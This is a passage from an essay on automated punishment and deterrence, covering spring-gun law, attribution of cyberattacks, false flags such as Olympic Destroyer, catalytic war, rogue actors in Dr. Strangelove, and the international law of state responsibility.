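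A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the California Supreme Court unanimously affirmed. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot Stephen in person. American courts had often excused the owner of a spring gun if it hit someone the owner could lawfully have shot in person. Burke (1974), in *People v. Ceballos*, refused to apply that exception in criminal law because an owner's guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. He added that Ceballos would have lost even under the exception, since nobody was home for the boys to endanger.

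Ceballos's defence also shows the danger of using a legal category as a trigger. A California statute appeared to permit killing to prevent any felony, and burglary was a felony. Burglary had once meant breaking into a house at night to commit a felony, but California had widened it to include walking into a shop to steal. Burke noted that, read literally, the two laws would let a store detective kill a shoplifter. The court confined the permission to violent crimes that threaten death or serious injury. A device programmed with the word "burglary" would have become deadlier each time the legislature widened the definition, without any change to the device itself.

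### The child and the firefighter

Burke called deadly devices "without mercy or discretion" and warned that they endanger children, firemen and policemen. Moore's opinion cites a Virginia case in which a policeman died when he opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop. The wire detects only that the door has moved, so a policeman checking the door triggers the device just as a burglar does.

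A child and a firefighter should escape the penalty for different reasons. The child may be doing something forbidden but is too young to bear full responsibility for it, while the firefighter is doing nothing forbidden and may have a duty to go in. To spare both, a designer would need one sensor to estimate age and another to establish a person's purpose. A warning sign doesn't solve the problem either, because a small child may not be able to read it and a firefighter may have to go in anyway.

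People make mistakes about intruders too, and having a person present does not guarantee restraint. The *Ceballos* opinion discusses an earlier California case in which a café owner hid inside his premises after dark and shot a burglar without warning, and the court found the killing justified. Bohlen and Burns argue only that a person who is present may notice that an intruder is harmless, however suspicious he looks, and that the law requires that person to believe in the danger before shooting. On this reasoning they defended a South Carolina decision that an owner who relies on a spring gun must answer for shooting harmless intruders, even those he might have been excused for shooting by mistake in person.

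Court cases show that harmless people set off spring guns in ways the owners had not considered. They cannot show how often the guns hit the wrong person, because a gun that frightened off a thief, or never fired, would rarely lead to a lawsuit.

The law is much more tolerant of barbed wire and spiked railings, which are just as indiscriminate. Bohlen and Burns found only two reported cases of travellers injured by them. In one, a pedestrian in Pennsylvania slipped on an icy pavement and impaled a hand on a spiked railing. The court held the owner not liable because he had good reason to fence off the area and such an accident was very unlikely. Bohlen and Burns explained that the law tolerates these barriers because the injuries they cause are slight and people can see them or know to expect them. Alexander's speed bump is acceptable for similar reasons.

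### What the remedies cost

A designer can add an exception for a known bad case, but not for one that nobody has thought of. The Berlin article could exempt the memorial guards, and a homeowner could fit a switch that disarms the gun when the fire alarm sounds. But the device must be able to detect each exception, and its mistakes add up. If a trigger has ten exceptions, and each wrongly applies to 2 percent of real offences independently of the others, about 18 percent of offences (1 − 0.98¹⁰) go unpunished. Some offenders will trigger an exception on purpose, for instance by setting off the fire alarm before breaking in.

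A catch-all clause can cover cases the rule did not foresee. The rule might exempt anyone with "a lawful reason to enter", as a standard would. A wire cannot apply those words, so the clause needs an interpreter, human or AI. Interpretation takes time and money in every case, and it weakens the commitment because an enemy can hope to persuade the interpreter. Designers can also use a catch-all to widen the rule, by forbidding a list of acts "and anything similar". That makes evasion harder, but people can no longer tell from the rule exactly what will bring the penalty.

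The remaining remedy is to narrow the trigger to cases where hardly anyone would doubt that an offence has occurred. The California court did this when it limited "felony" to violent crimes that endanger people. Like a higher threshold, a narrower trigger misses more offences, and anyone who reads the rule can see which ones. Schelling described how a child told not to go into the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade a little deeper, so that no single step seems worth punishing. A government facing Kahn's machine could test the machine's code in the same way. If the code covered only unmistakable acts of war, it would leave out the minor provocations that Kahn's second machine was supposed to prevent.

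## Who did it? Attribution and false flags

Kahn's criminal code applied only to the Soviet Union, so his machine would have treated every violation as a Soviet one. Most victims have more than one possible attacker, so they need attribution, the finding that a particular party committed the act. The evidence for attribution can be poor even when nobody doubts that an attack took place.

### Three suspects and a published rule

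Suppose a country has suffered an attack that only A, B or C could have carried out. Based on past attacks, the chance that A did it is 50 percent, with 30 percent for B and 20 percent for C. Investigators then find evidence that points to A, such as traffic from computers on A's territory. This evidence appears in 90 percent of A's attacks, 40 percent of B's and 10 percent of C's.

Out of 100 such attacks, the evidence would appear in 59, and A would be guilty in 45 of those, or about 76 percent. This calculation applies Bayes' rule to three suspects. The country now announces that it will automatically punish A whenever such evidence appears. A attacks less often, and B attacks more because it can expect A to be blamed for 40 percent of its attacks. The table uses assumed new shares of 20 percent for A, 60 percent for B and 20 percent for the third suspect.

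| Culprit | Attacks before the rule | With evidence against A | Attacks after the rule | With evidence against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 30 | 12 | 60 | 24 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | 100 | 44 |

A is now guilty in only 18 of 44 cases, about 41 percent. B has become the most likely culprit, but the rule still punishes A. If the total number of attacks stays the same, the rule wrongly punishes A 26 times, compared with 14 under the old pattern of attacks.

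B can also tamper with the evidence. If it learns to imitate A well enough to leave the evidence in 80 percent of its attacks, A is guilty in only 18 of 68 cases, about 26 percent. The designer may have calculated the original 76 percent correctly, but it was based on attacks made before anyone had read the rule, and publishing the rule changes how attackers behave.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

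The example simply assumes that B will attack more. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a model that explains why it might. The model has one defender and several potential attackers, and the game has two stages:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. It then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

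The signal can lead to a false alarm, a missed offence or a wrong target.

Like a firm in Green and Porter's cartel, an attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of punishment that the offence brings.

The defender gains by punishing the culprit but loses by punishing an innocent party. Let *y* be the benefit of retaliating, as a fraction of the extra cost of hitting the wrong party. The defender punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure.

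That chance depends on how often every suspect attacks. If A becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect A more after any given attack and the others less. The others then run a smaller risk of punishment, so they attack more too. If the defender blamed A for everything, B could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot deter its enemies one at a time and should not ignore a minor enemy.

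This process does not make attacks escalate endlessly, because suspicion is relative. If all the attackers doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. The model therefore always settles on a single pattern of attacks and punishments.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

In this model, reducing false alarms always helps the defender. Detecting more attacks also always helps if the defender identifies the newly detected attackers correctly, or if its ability to identify them is independent of its ability to detect them. But the defender is better off missing an attack completely than detecting one it cannot attribute confidently enough to retaliate, because such an attack makes the evidence against everyone else less clear.

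Detecting more attacks can backfire if the defender cannot tell who was behind them. In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure. Suppose each rival gets 90 opportunities. At first Israel attacks 72 times and Saudi Arabia 45 times, with these results:

- Of the Israeli attacks, 48 look Israeli and Iran misses 24.
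- Of the Saudi attacks, 15 look Israeli, 15 look Saudi and Iran misses 15.

An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli in 48 of 63 cases, or 76 percent, and an attack that looks Saudi is always Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates whether the attack looks Israeli or Saudi.

Iran then improves its sensors and detects the 24 Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Now only 15 of the 39 attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. No longer deterred, Saudi Arabia attacks at all 90 opportunities, and 30 of those attacks look Israeli. The share of Israeli-looking attacks that are Israeli falls to 48 of 78, or 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, and the total rises from 117 attacks to 180.

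A fixed trigger would prevent this collapse because it would keep punishing whichever country the evidence pointed to. Both rivals would face the same risks as before, and attacks would stay at 117. But Iran would punish Saudi Arabia 39 times, 24 of them for Israeli attacks. Automation can therefore preserve deterrence in this example, but only if Iran accepts that most of its punishments of Saudi Arabia will be mistaken.

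Seeking more certainty can also backfire, even with a single suspect. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States retaliates against some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, and then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but when it is missing, a false alarm seems more likely, so the United States retaliates less often. In the paper's example, the snippet is found in only a quarter of attacks, too few for those cases alone to deter North Korea, which then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

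All these results assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. A defender could only gain by secretly improving its evidence, but it gives up that advantage if it publishes its trigger condition.

### How hard to hit back

In the model, a defender that is more willing to retaliate faces fewer attacks, and adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. Adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked may use that weapon when it would otherwise have used a harsher one. The model leaves out some possible drawbacks of harsher weapons, such as the danger of making nuclear threats seem normal.

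The model also covers the case where the defender can commit to a policy in advance, as an automated sanction would allow. All the attackers then attack less. But the best policy can punish less after some kinds of evidence. In one example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence. With commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. The firm response deters so many attacks that most of the remaining cases of moderate evidence are false alarms.

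The location of a server is weak evidence of who launched a cyberattack, and a government punished on that basis would often be innocent. This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, which Baliga and colleagues discuss, to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory.

Concentrating on the most obvious suspects is also a mistake. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers, Baliga and colleagues warn that "focusing just on China and Russia" tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive. They recommend threatening the countries that a threat is most likely to influence, for example because their attacks are easy to identify, which may not be the most aggressive countries.

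*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that a defender who cannot attribute attacks reliably can sometimes gain by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. But a designer who is vague about the trigger itself gives up some of the fair warning that Alexander required.

### The Olympic false flag

In a false-flag attack, the attacker plants evidence to shift the blame to someone else. Baliga and colleagues extended their model to work out whom such an attacker would imitate. The best choice is a party that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe evidence against it.

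North Korea fitted this description in February 2018, when a computer worm struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) describes how the worm, Olympic Destroyer, temporarily disabled computer systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. Its code for erasing data closely resembled code from earlier attacks that the American government had attributed to North Korea.

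The worm also contained a Rich header, a record of the tools programmers used to build a piece of software. SecurityWeek reported that this header exactly matched the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found the header in no other files in its database. A trigger that relied on such matches would have identified North Korea with high confidence.

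Other details did not fit. According to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018), the North Korean attacks had always protected their malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas this worm used "123". Kaspersky also found that the header had no connection with the rest of the program, and concluded that somebody had deliberately copied it from Lazarus. American officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had also used North Korean internet addresses.

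A perfect match in a database shows that other hackers are unlikely to produce the same header by accident, but not how likely they are to forge it. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers predicted that someone would find it and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove.

Similar code can mislead investigators even when nobody has forged evidence. Researchers at Cisco Talos noted that separate groups may take code from the same source, as ordinary programmers do. The forgers of Olympic Destroyer were careless about the password, and a better forgery might have left no inconsistency to find. Known false flags are therefore a biased sample, because the most successful ones are still attributed to someone else.

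### MonsterMind and other people's computers

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, described an automatic system for responding to cyberattacks. *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (Zetter 2014), published in Wired, reported that the agency was developing software that would neutralise foreign attacks instantly and could also retaliate. The programme would look for patterns of internet traffic that indicated a known or suspected attack and block it from entering the country. Schneier, in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, calls it "an automatic strike-back system". The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* adds that it was still "in the works", so it is an example of a design with no operating record.

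Blocking and striking back require different kinds of evidence. Software that blocks an attack only has to recognise harmful traffic, whoever sent it, and a mistake interrupts somebody's connection. To strike back, the software has to find the attacker, but an internet address identifies at most the last computer the traffic came from, which may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

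Attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, or falsify its origin. Snowden gave the example of someone in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia. The Moscow Times (2014) quoted him as saying, "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." The retaliation would hurt patients at a hospital that had no part in the attack, and Russia might see it as an unprovoked American attack.

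Something similar nearly happened without automation. In 1998, as Baliga and colleagues recount, the US Defense Department discovered intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The attacks came through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The crisis had made Iraq a natural suspect, and investigators needed time to find anyone else. A system that retaliated instantly would have hit the computers in Abu Dhabi.

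### Catalytic war

A hacker who uses a hospital's computer usually wants to avoid punishment, but a more dangerous attacker might want somebody else to be punished. Cold War strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the catalysts that start a chemical reaction and are unchanged by it. In 1962 Kobe published a theory of it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

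No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. Barrett's fault tree for the Dead Hand includes a third-country attack that could start one, because the system might treat another country's bomb on Moscow as an American strike. A country trying to provoke such a war would only have to satisfy the trigger condition, without persuading a sceptical leader that the Americans were guilty.

Harsher penalties are usually expected to deter attacks, but they can encourage an attacker who wants a rival punished. Suppose B can spend $10 million on an attack that has a 40 percent chance of getting its rival A punished, at no risk to B. If A's punishment is worth $20 million to B, the attack has an expected value of $8 million, which is less than it costs. If the designer doubles the penalty, and its value to B doubles too, the expected value rises to $16 million and the attack becomes worthwhile. Baliga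 and colleagues' finding that a more destructive weapon always helps does not cover this case, because no attacker in their model cares whether another one suffers retaliation.

Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a fictional scenario in which a group without nuclear weapons carries out a cyber operation against two nuclear powers and deceives each into blaming the other. One expects an attack and strikes first, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression. The article argues that AI and cyber weapons make such provocations easier for groups that could never obtain a nuclear bomb, and that leaders in a crisis are less likely to check the evidence carefully. Better analysis or a message between the two governments could expose the deception in time, but two automatic systems responding to each other's apparent attacks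 would leave no time for either.

### How quickly and reliably investigators name a culprit

The *Attribution Tracker* of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, shows that most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, though some take 50 months or longer. The average time is falling. These figures include attackers who name themselves, as criminals often do when they demand a ransom. Official statements by governments generally take longer. American officials were blaming Russia for Olympic Destroyer within weeks, but according to the sources listed in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, the British government made its public accusation in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

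Governments are still slow to attribute attacks publicly. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that hackers broke into Germany's air traffic control company in August 2024, and that the German government officially blamed a Russian state-sponsored group only in 2025. The press had pointed to Russia soon after the intrusion. The repository recorded no case in 2025 in which several countries jointly attributed a specific attack on an EU member state. A government may know the culprit and stay silent for political reasons, so a delay in public attribution does not prove that investigators were still unsure.

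Investigators rarely rely on one clue. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) lists several kinds: internet addresses and domain names that attackers have used before, similarities in code, signs of the attackers' language or time zone, informants and public data. Addresses are easy to change, so many analysts put more trust in a group's usual techniques and tools.

Those habits are less distinctive than analysts had hoped. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) compared the known behaviour of hacking groups in two public databases. In the smaller one, 82 percent of the 152 groups had at least one technique or piece of software that no other group used. Adding the larger database brought the total to 807 groups and reduced the share to 29 percent. Including the security flaws that each group exploits, and further techniques from published reports, raised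 it only to 36 percent. A combination of common habits might still identify some of the other 64 percent, but many behaviours may seem unique only because nobody has yet reported another group using them.

More recent work also suggests that attribution is difficult. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (2026) finds that attackers who run their operations through certain hidden parts of an anonymity network leave no usable trail of addresses, and recommends that governments rely on behaviour instead. *ARCANE* (2026) used an 18-month simulation to test a method for recognising the same attackers across different campaigns. The method's average confidence stayed at about 15 to 20 percent, well below the 85 percent required for a high-confidence attribution. The paper's explanation is that sophisticated attackers resemble one another. However, a simulation of one method cannot show how well an intelligence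 agency with informants would do.

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), AI could help investigators sort through large amounts of evidence but could also let attackers imitate one another's style. If many attackers use similar AI tools, their habits will become harder to tell apart.

Investigators may correctly identify the group behind an attack but miss the government behind the group. Rottinger and colleagues found that the most active hacking group in Europe in 2025 was NoName057(16), which floods websites with traffic until they fail. In 2022 and 2023, analysts and governments believed it was a group of pro-Russian volunteers. In December 2025, the United States and its partners concluded that an organisation set up on behalf of the Kremlin had created the group and helped to choose its targets. If a trigger had relied on the earlier assessment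 and punished governments only for attacks by their own agencies, Russia would have avoided sanctions for these attacks for more than three years, even with every attack attributed to the right group.

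## An attack nobody ordered: the rogue actor

Even when investigators name the right country, its government may not have ordered the attack. A rogue actor is someone who uses a principal's means or position to act without its orders, or against them. Unlike hackers who plant a false flag to fake a connection to another country, a rogue general does belong to the country whose weapons he uses, so better attribution would only confirm where the attack came from.

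In *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general, Jack D. Ripper, goes mad and sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. He uses an emergency plan that lets a commander order nuclear retaliation if an enemy has destroyed Washington, although no enemy has done so. The president learns of the order after the planes have left. He telephones the Soviet premier, admits what has happened and helps the Soviet air defences find the bombers.

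The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, which will go off after a nuclear attack or if anyone tries to disarm it. A British officer works out the recall code, and every surviving bomber turns back except one, which drops its bomb because its damaged radio cannot receive the code. In *Omnicide*, an excerpt from his book about his years as an American nuclear planner, Daniel Ellsberg notes that this single explosion triggers the machine, which the premier had installed before telling the world about it.

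The machine correctly detects a nuclear attack and identifies the bomber as American. But the American government has not authorised the attack and is helping to shoot the planes down. Killing the American public for it would punish the wrong target, even if the machine spared the rest of the world.

### Accidents and decisions

Kubrick based the film on *Red Alert*, a thriller that Peter George published in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling rated the novel above any nonfiction then available on how a war might start. The novel's general believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable, and that his country will fight on very bad terms unless he forces it to strike first. Schelling was impressed that a writer could invent such a plausible plot, but he did not conclude that the real Air Force was so easy to subvert.

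Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident or mischief can at most prompt leaders to choose war, so governments should work on how leaders make that choice as well as on preventing accidents. Leaders are most likely to decide too quickly when they believe that striking first brings an enormous advantage. A country whose weapons can survive a surprise attack can take a few minutes to check where some mischief came from. Its enemy knows this and has less reason to panic. Schelling also wanted each government to be able to tell the other that an accident had happened and ask it "to sit still until the dust settles".

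The leaders in the film do much of what Schelling recommended. They talk and share information, and neither of them wants a war. This makes no difference, because an automatic trigger allows an accident to cause a war without anyone deciding to start one.

In *Red Alert*, the two governments bargain while one bomber is still in the air, and the president offers to let the Soviets destroy Atlantic City if the plane destroys a Soviet city. Schelling found the details of this bargaining less plausible than the rest of the book, but thought the bargaining deserved the most attention. The exchange would be terrible and would kill innocent people in Atlantic City, but it would end the conflict without a general war. The leaders can consider it only because they know that nobody in Washington ordered the attack.

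Real Soviet leaders might have shown similar restraint. According to Podvig, they might have dismissed a single missile launch, like a single explosion, as an accident. They also took precautions against rogue actors on their own side. In the early years, a separate directorate of the defence ministry kept the warheads in storage, so the missiles on duty had none. The engineers who later designed the command system studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact, though no safety record could be long enough to show whether they succeeded.

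A rule that lets a single missile pass treats the size of an attack as evidence of whether a government ordered it. A rogue officer can usually reach only a few weapons, while a government that wanted a nuclear war is very unlikely to start it with one. Petrov reasoned in much the same way about the five missiles his system reported. But this inference can fail in both directions. Ripper commands a wing of bombers, and a submarine captain may have more than a dozen missiles. A government that knew the rule could also fire one missile at Moscow and call it an accident.

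### An excuse that attackers can fake

If a designer responded to *Dr. Strangelove* by adding an exception for unauthorised attacks, a government that wanted to attack could tell an officer to do it and claim afterwards that he had acted alone. Suppose the attack is worth 40 to the government, the penalty is a loss of 100, and investigators have a 30 percent chance of exposing the lie. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 100, or 30, so the government gains 10 on average by attacking.

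Without the exception, the government would lose 100 to gain 40, so it would have no reason to attack. But it would lose 100 whenever an officer really did act alone. If the chance of that were 1 percent each year, the same as the risk of accidental war that Kahn rejected, the chance of it happening at least once in thirty years would be about 26 percent.

Better investigation would help, since the attack is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 40 percent. But a secret order may leave little evidence, and the government that gave the order holds most of it.

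Another possibility is a smaller penalty for attacks that appear unauthorised. If this penalty is *s*, a disguised attack costs the government 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × *s* on average, which exceeds 40 once *s* is above about 14.3. A penalty of 15 would therefore deter disguised attacks, and a government whose officer really went rogue would lose 15 instead of 100. If investigators wrongly blame the government for 5 percent of rogue attacks, its average loss from a rogue attack rises to about 19.

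The designer could also excuse only governments that help to stop the attack, as the president does in the film. A government that had secretly ordered the attack could offer the same help, but that would spoil its own plan. If helping cut the value of the attack from 40 to 10, an expected penalty of 30 would be enough to deter it.

| Rule for attacks that appear unauthorised | Value of a disguised attack | Expected penalty for it | Penalty after a genuine rogue attack |
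|---|---|---|---|
| Full excuse | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| No excuse | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Reduced penalty of 15 | 40 | 40.5 | 15 |
| Excuse only for governments that help stop the attack | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The last row assumes that investigators never blame an innocent government and that there is time to help. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back, but a long-range missile takes about half an hour and nobody can recall it.

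A doomsday machine could not use either of the last two rules. It has only one penalty and cannot impose 15 percent of it. Like Kahn's computer, it has no input for messages, so the president's telephone call cannot affect it.

### When the principal answers for everything

The usual defence of ignoring whether an attack was authorised is that strict liability makes principals control their forces. Suppose the government in the example could cut the yearly chance of a rogue attack from 1 percent to 0.2 percent by fitting better locks to its weapons and requiring a second officer's consent. The risk over thirty years would fall from 26 percent to about 6 percent. With a penalty of 100, the government's expected loss would fall from 1 a year to 0.2, so it would be willing to spend up to 0.8 a year on these precautions. If rogue attacks were fully excused, the precautions would not reduce its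 expected penalties.

Schelling pointed out that, for a given number of weapons, a larger budget can pay for more reliable communications and command procedures, while a small one may leave them poorly protected against confusion and mischief. Under strict liability, nobody has to find out who gave the order.

This defence assumes that principals know about the rule. In the film, the president might have cancelled the emergency plan if he had known that one bomb would end the world. Such secrecy is plausible. A 2009 article on Perimeter from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator of the time, who was never told that the system existed.

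The defence also assumes that principals can do more than they already do. A nuclear power already has strong reasons to stop its generals from starting a war, even without the threat of a further penalty. Many of the remaining precautions would weaken its deterrent, because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with headquarters. Both superpowers planned for retaliation in case their leaders were killed, and the emergency plan Ripper uses is a fictional version of this. A government that knowingly accepts the risk of an officer abusing such a plan is partly to blame if one does, but the citizens who would die in the other side's retaliation probably never heard of the plan.

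A fixed penalty can also remove the principal's reason to limit the damage. In the film, General Turgidson, one of the president's advisers, argues that because the Soviets will retaliate against Ripper's attack anyway, the president should follow it with an all-out strike to destroy most of their missiles on the ground. The president refuses. Turgidson's argument would be stronger if the penalty were the same for one bomb as for a thousand, so a penalty should increase with the damage and depend on what the principal does after learning of the attack.

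Ripper is counting on the president to agree with Turgidson. He expects the threat of Soviet retaliation to force his own government into the war he wants. A penalty aimed at the United States does not deter him, and his plan depends on it.

### Attackers who want their own side punished

Extremist groups without nuclear weapons use similar tactics. *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by the political scientists Kydd and Walter, models extremists who attack to wreck a peace agreement between an enemy and the moderates on their own side. The extremists succeed if the attack convinces the enemy that the moderates cannot be trusted to keep the agreement, even if the enemy does not respond militarily.

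The enemy cannot easily see how hard the moderates have tried to restrain the extremists, so it has to judge them mainly by whether an attack happens. After an attack, it does not know whether the moderates were unable to prevent it or unwilling to try.

An attack lowers the enemy's trust in the moderates more when the moderates seem strong. Suppose the enemy starts out 60 percent sure that the moderates are sincere, and that insincere moderates, who make no effort, would fail to prevent an attack 70 percent of the time. If strong, sincere moderates would fail only 10 percent of the time, an attack would lower the enemy's confidence in strong moderates from 60 percent to about 18 percent (0.06 / 0.34). Weak moderates might fail 60 percent of the time even if they were sincere, so an attack would lower confidence in them only to about 56 percent.

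This is why *Sabotaging the Peace* finds that extremists are most likely to succeed when the enemy believes the moderates are strong. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), apply the finding to Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, which timed attacks to coincide with steps in the 1990s peace process. The attacks were especially effective after Yasser Arafat won the 1996 Palestinian election. His victory showed Israelis that he was popular and powerful, so they took the attacks as a sign that he could stop Hamas but did not want to.

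Extremists have the most to gain from making their own side look guilty when the principal is strong enough to prevent an attack, which is also when strict liability looks fairest. A rule that automatically ended a peace agreement after any attack would help them further, because they would no longer have to persuade anyone that the moderates were insincere. If they had a 10 percent chance of carrying out an attack each month, the agreement would have only about an 8 percent chance of lasting two years (0.9²⁴).

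Kydd and Walter treat provocation as a separate strategy, in which extremists try to goad a government into retaliating. The extremists want the retaliation to harm civilians in their home territory, so that those civilians come to support them. Kydd and Walter's example is the Basque separatist group ETA. For years Spain answered ETA's attacks with repressive measures against the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even if they did not condone the attacks. David Lake's *Rational Extremism* (2002) likewise argues that extremists use terror to provoke a disproportionate response that drives moderates to their side.

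Provocation does not work against every government. Extremists cannot provoke a government that is too committed to human rights to punish people indiscriminately, and a government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people they hope to win over. If a government committed to human rights installed an automated sanction against a whole population, it would lose its protection, because extremists could set off the punishment by meeting the trigger condition, without having to anger its leaders.

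Kydd and Walter accept that a large military response can make a country safer if it destroys a group's leadership or deters other groups, even if it also radicalises some moderates. They generally recommend responses that hit the terrorists and spare the people around them, which requires good intelligence. To prevent sabotage, they suggest outside monitors who can report whether the moderates are keeping their promises. Their evidence is mostly individual cases, and some of it is weak. For example, they cite a 2004 video in which Osama bin Laden boasted that the Bush administration was easy to provoke, but he had an obvious motive to say so.

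### How the law treats unauthorised acts

One of Kydd and Walter's examples of sabotage led to an important judgment on when a state is responsible for acts it did not order. In November 1979 Iranian radicals seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Three days earlier, photographers had caught Iran's relatively moderate prime minister shaking hands with Brzezinski at a meeting. Kydd and Walter argue that the radicals wanted to prevent a reconciliation.

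The International Court of Justice did not treat the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran as an act of the Iranian state, although it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The court held that the occupation became an act of the state when Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's revolutionary leader, approved it and decided that it should continue. A trigger that checked for state authority on the day of the seizure would have missed this later decision.

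Article 11 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, makes a state responsible for an act that was not originally its own if the state acknowledges and adopts the act, and only to the extent that it does so. A state does not become responsible by expressing general approval of the act.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials and soldiers do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. One reason for this rule is that a state could otherwise disguise an act it ordered as the work of a rogue official. In 1898 the Spanish government warned that any other rule would end up authorising abuse, because there is usually no practical way to prove whether an official acted on orders.

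A French-Mexican claims commission applied the same principle in the *Caire* case of 1929. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a Frenchman, and when that failed they took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that Mexico gave them. By this reasoning, the United States would be responsible for Ripper's attack, but not for an off-duty officer who killed a neighbour in a private quarrel.

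Article 8 covers people outside the state's organisation, such as militias and volunteers. The state is responsible for their actions only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed and equipped. It held that the United States was responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for their abuses unless there was proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. This rule protects a state from being blamed for everything its allies do, but it also lets a state arm a group and deliberately avoid learning its targets.

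These articles can make states responsible for so much partly because they limit what an injured state may do about it. The responsible state must stop the wrongful act and repair the damage. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards that state. Articles 49 to 53 set these limits:

- Countermeasures may target only the responsible state, and their purpose must be to make it comply.
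- They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights.
- They must end as soon as the other state has met its obligations.

A state that takes countermeasures based on a mistaken accusation may itself be breaking the law. Article 7 therefore resembles the "no excuse" rule in the table, but with a much smaller penalty. A system that automatically froze a country's assets after a cyberattack might qualify as an urgent measure, provided someone could quickly release them. Nuclear retaliation could never be a lawful countermeasure, so its defenders would have to rely on the separate law of self-defence.

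Employers' liability works similarly. In Britain and many other countries, a firm pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it has forbidden those acts. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival and caused an accident. The company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay.

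A firm is generally not liable for an employee's actions if the employee was pursuing purely personal aims. An employee of the UK supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues to harm the company. The trial judge held Morrisons liable but was troubled that his ruling might seem to further the culprit's aims. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court reversed the decision because the employee had been pursuing a personal vendetta. This exception can thwart some people who want their own principal punished, but it depends on a finding about motive, and the final ruling came six years after the leak. It might not cover Ripper, who thought he was serving his country.

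The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with rogue attacks more directly in an agreement they signed in September 1971. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.

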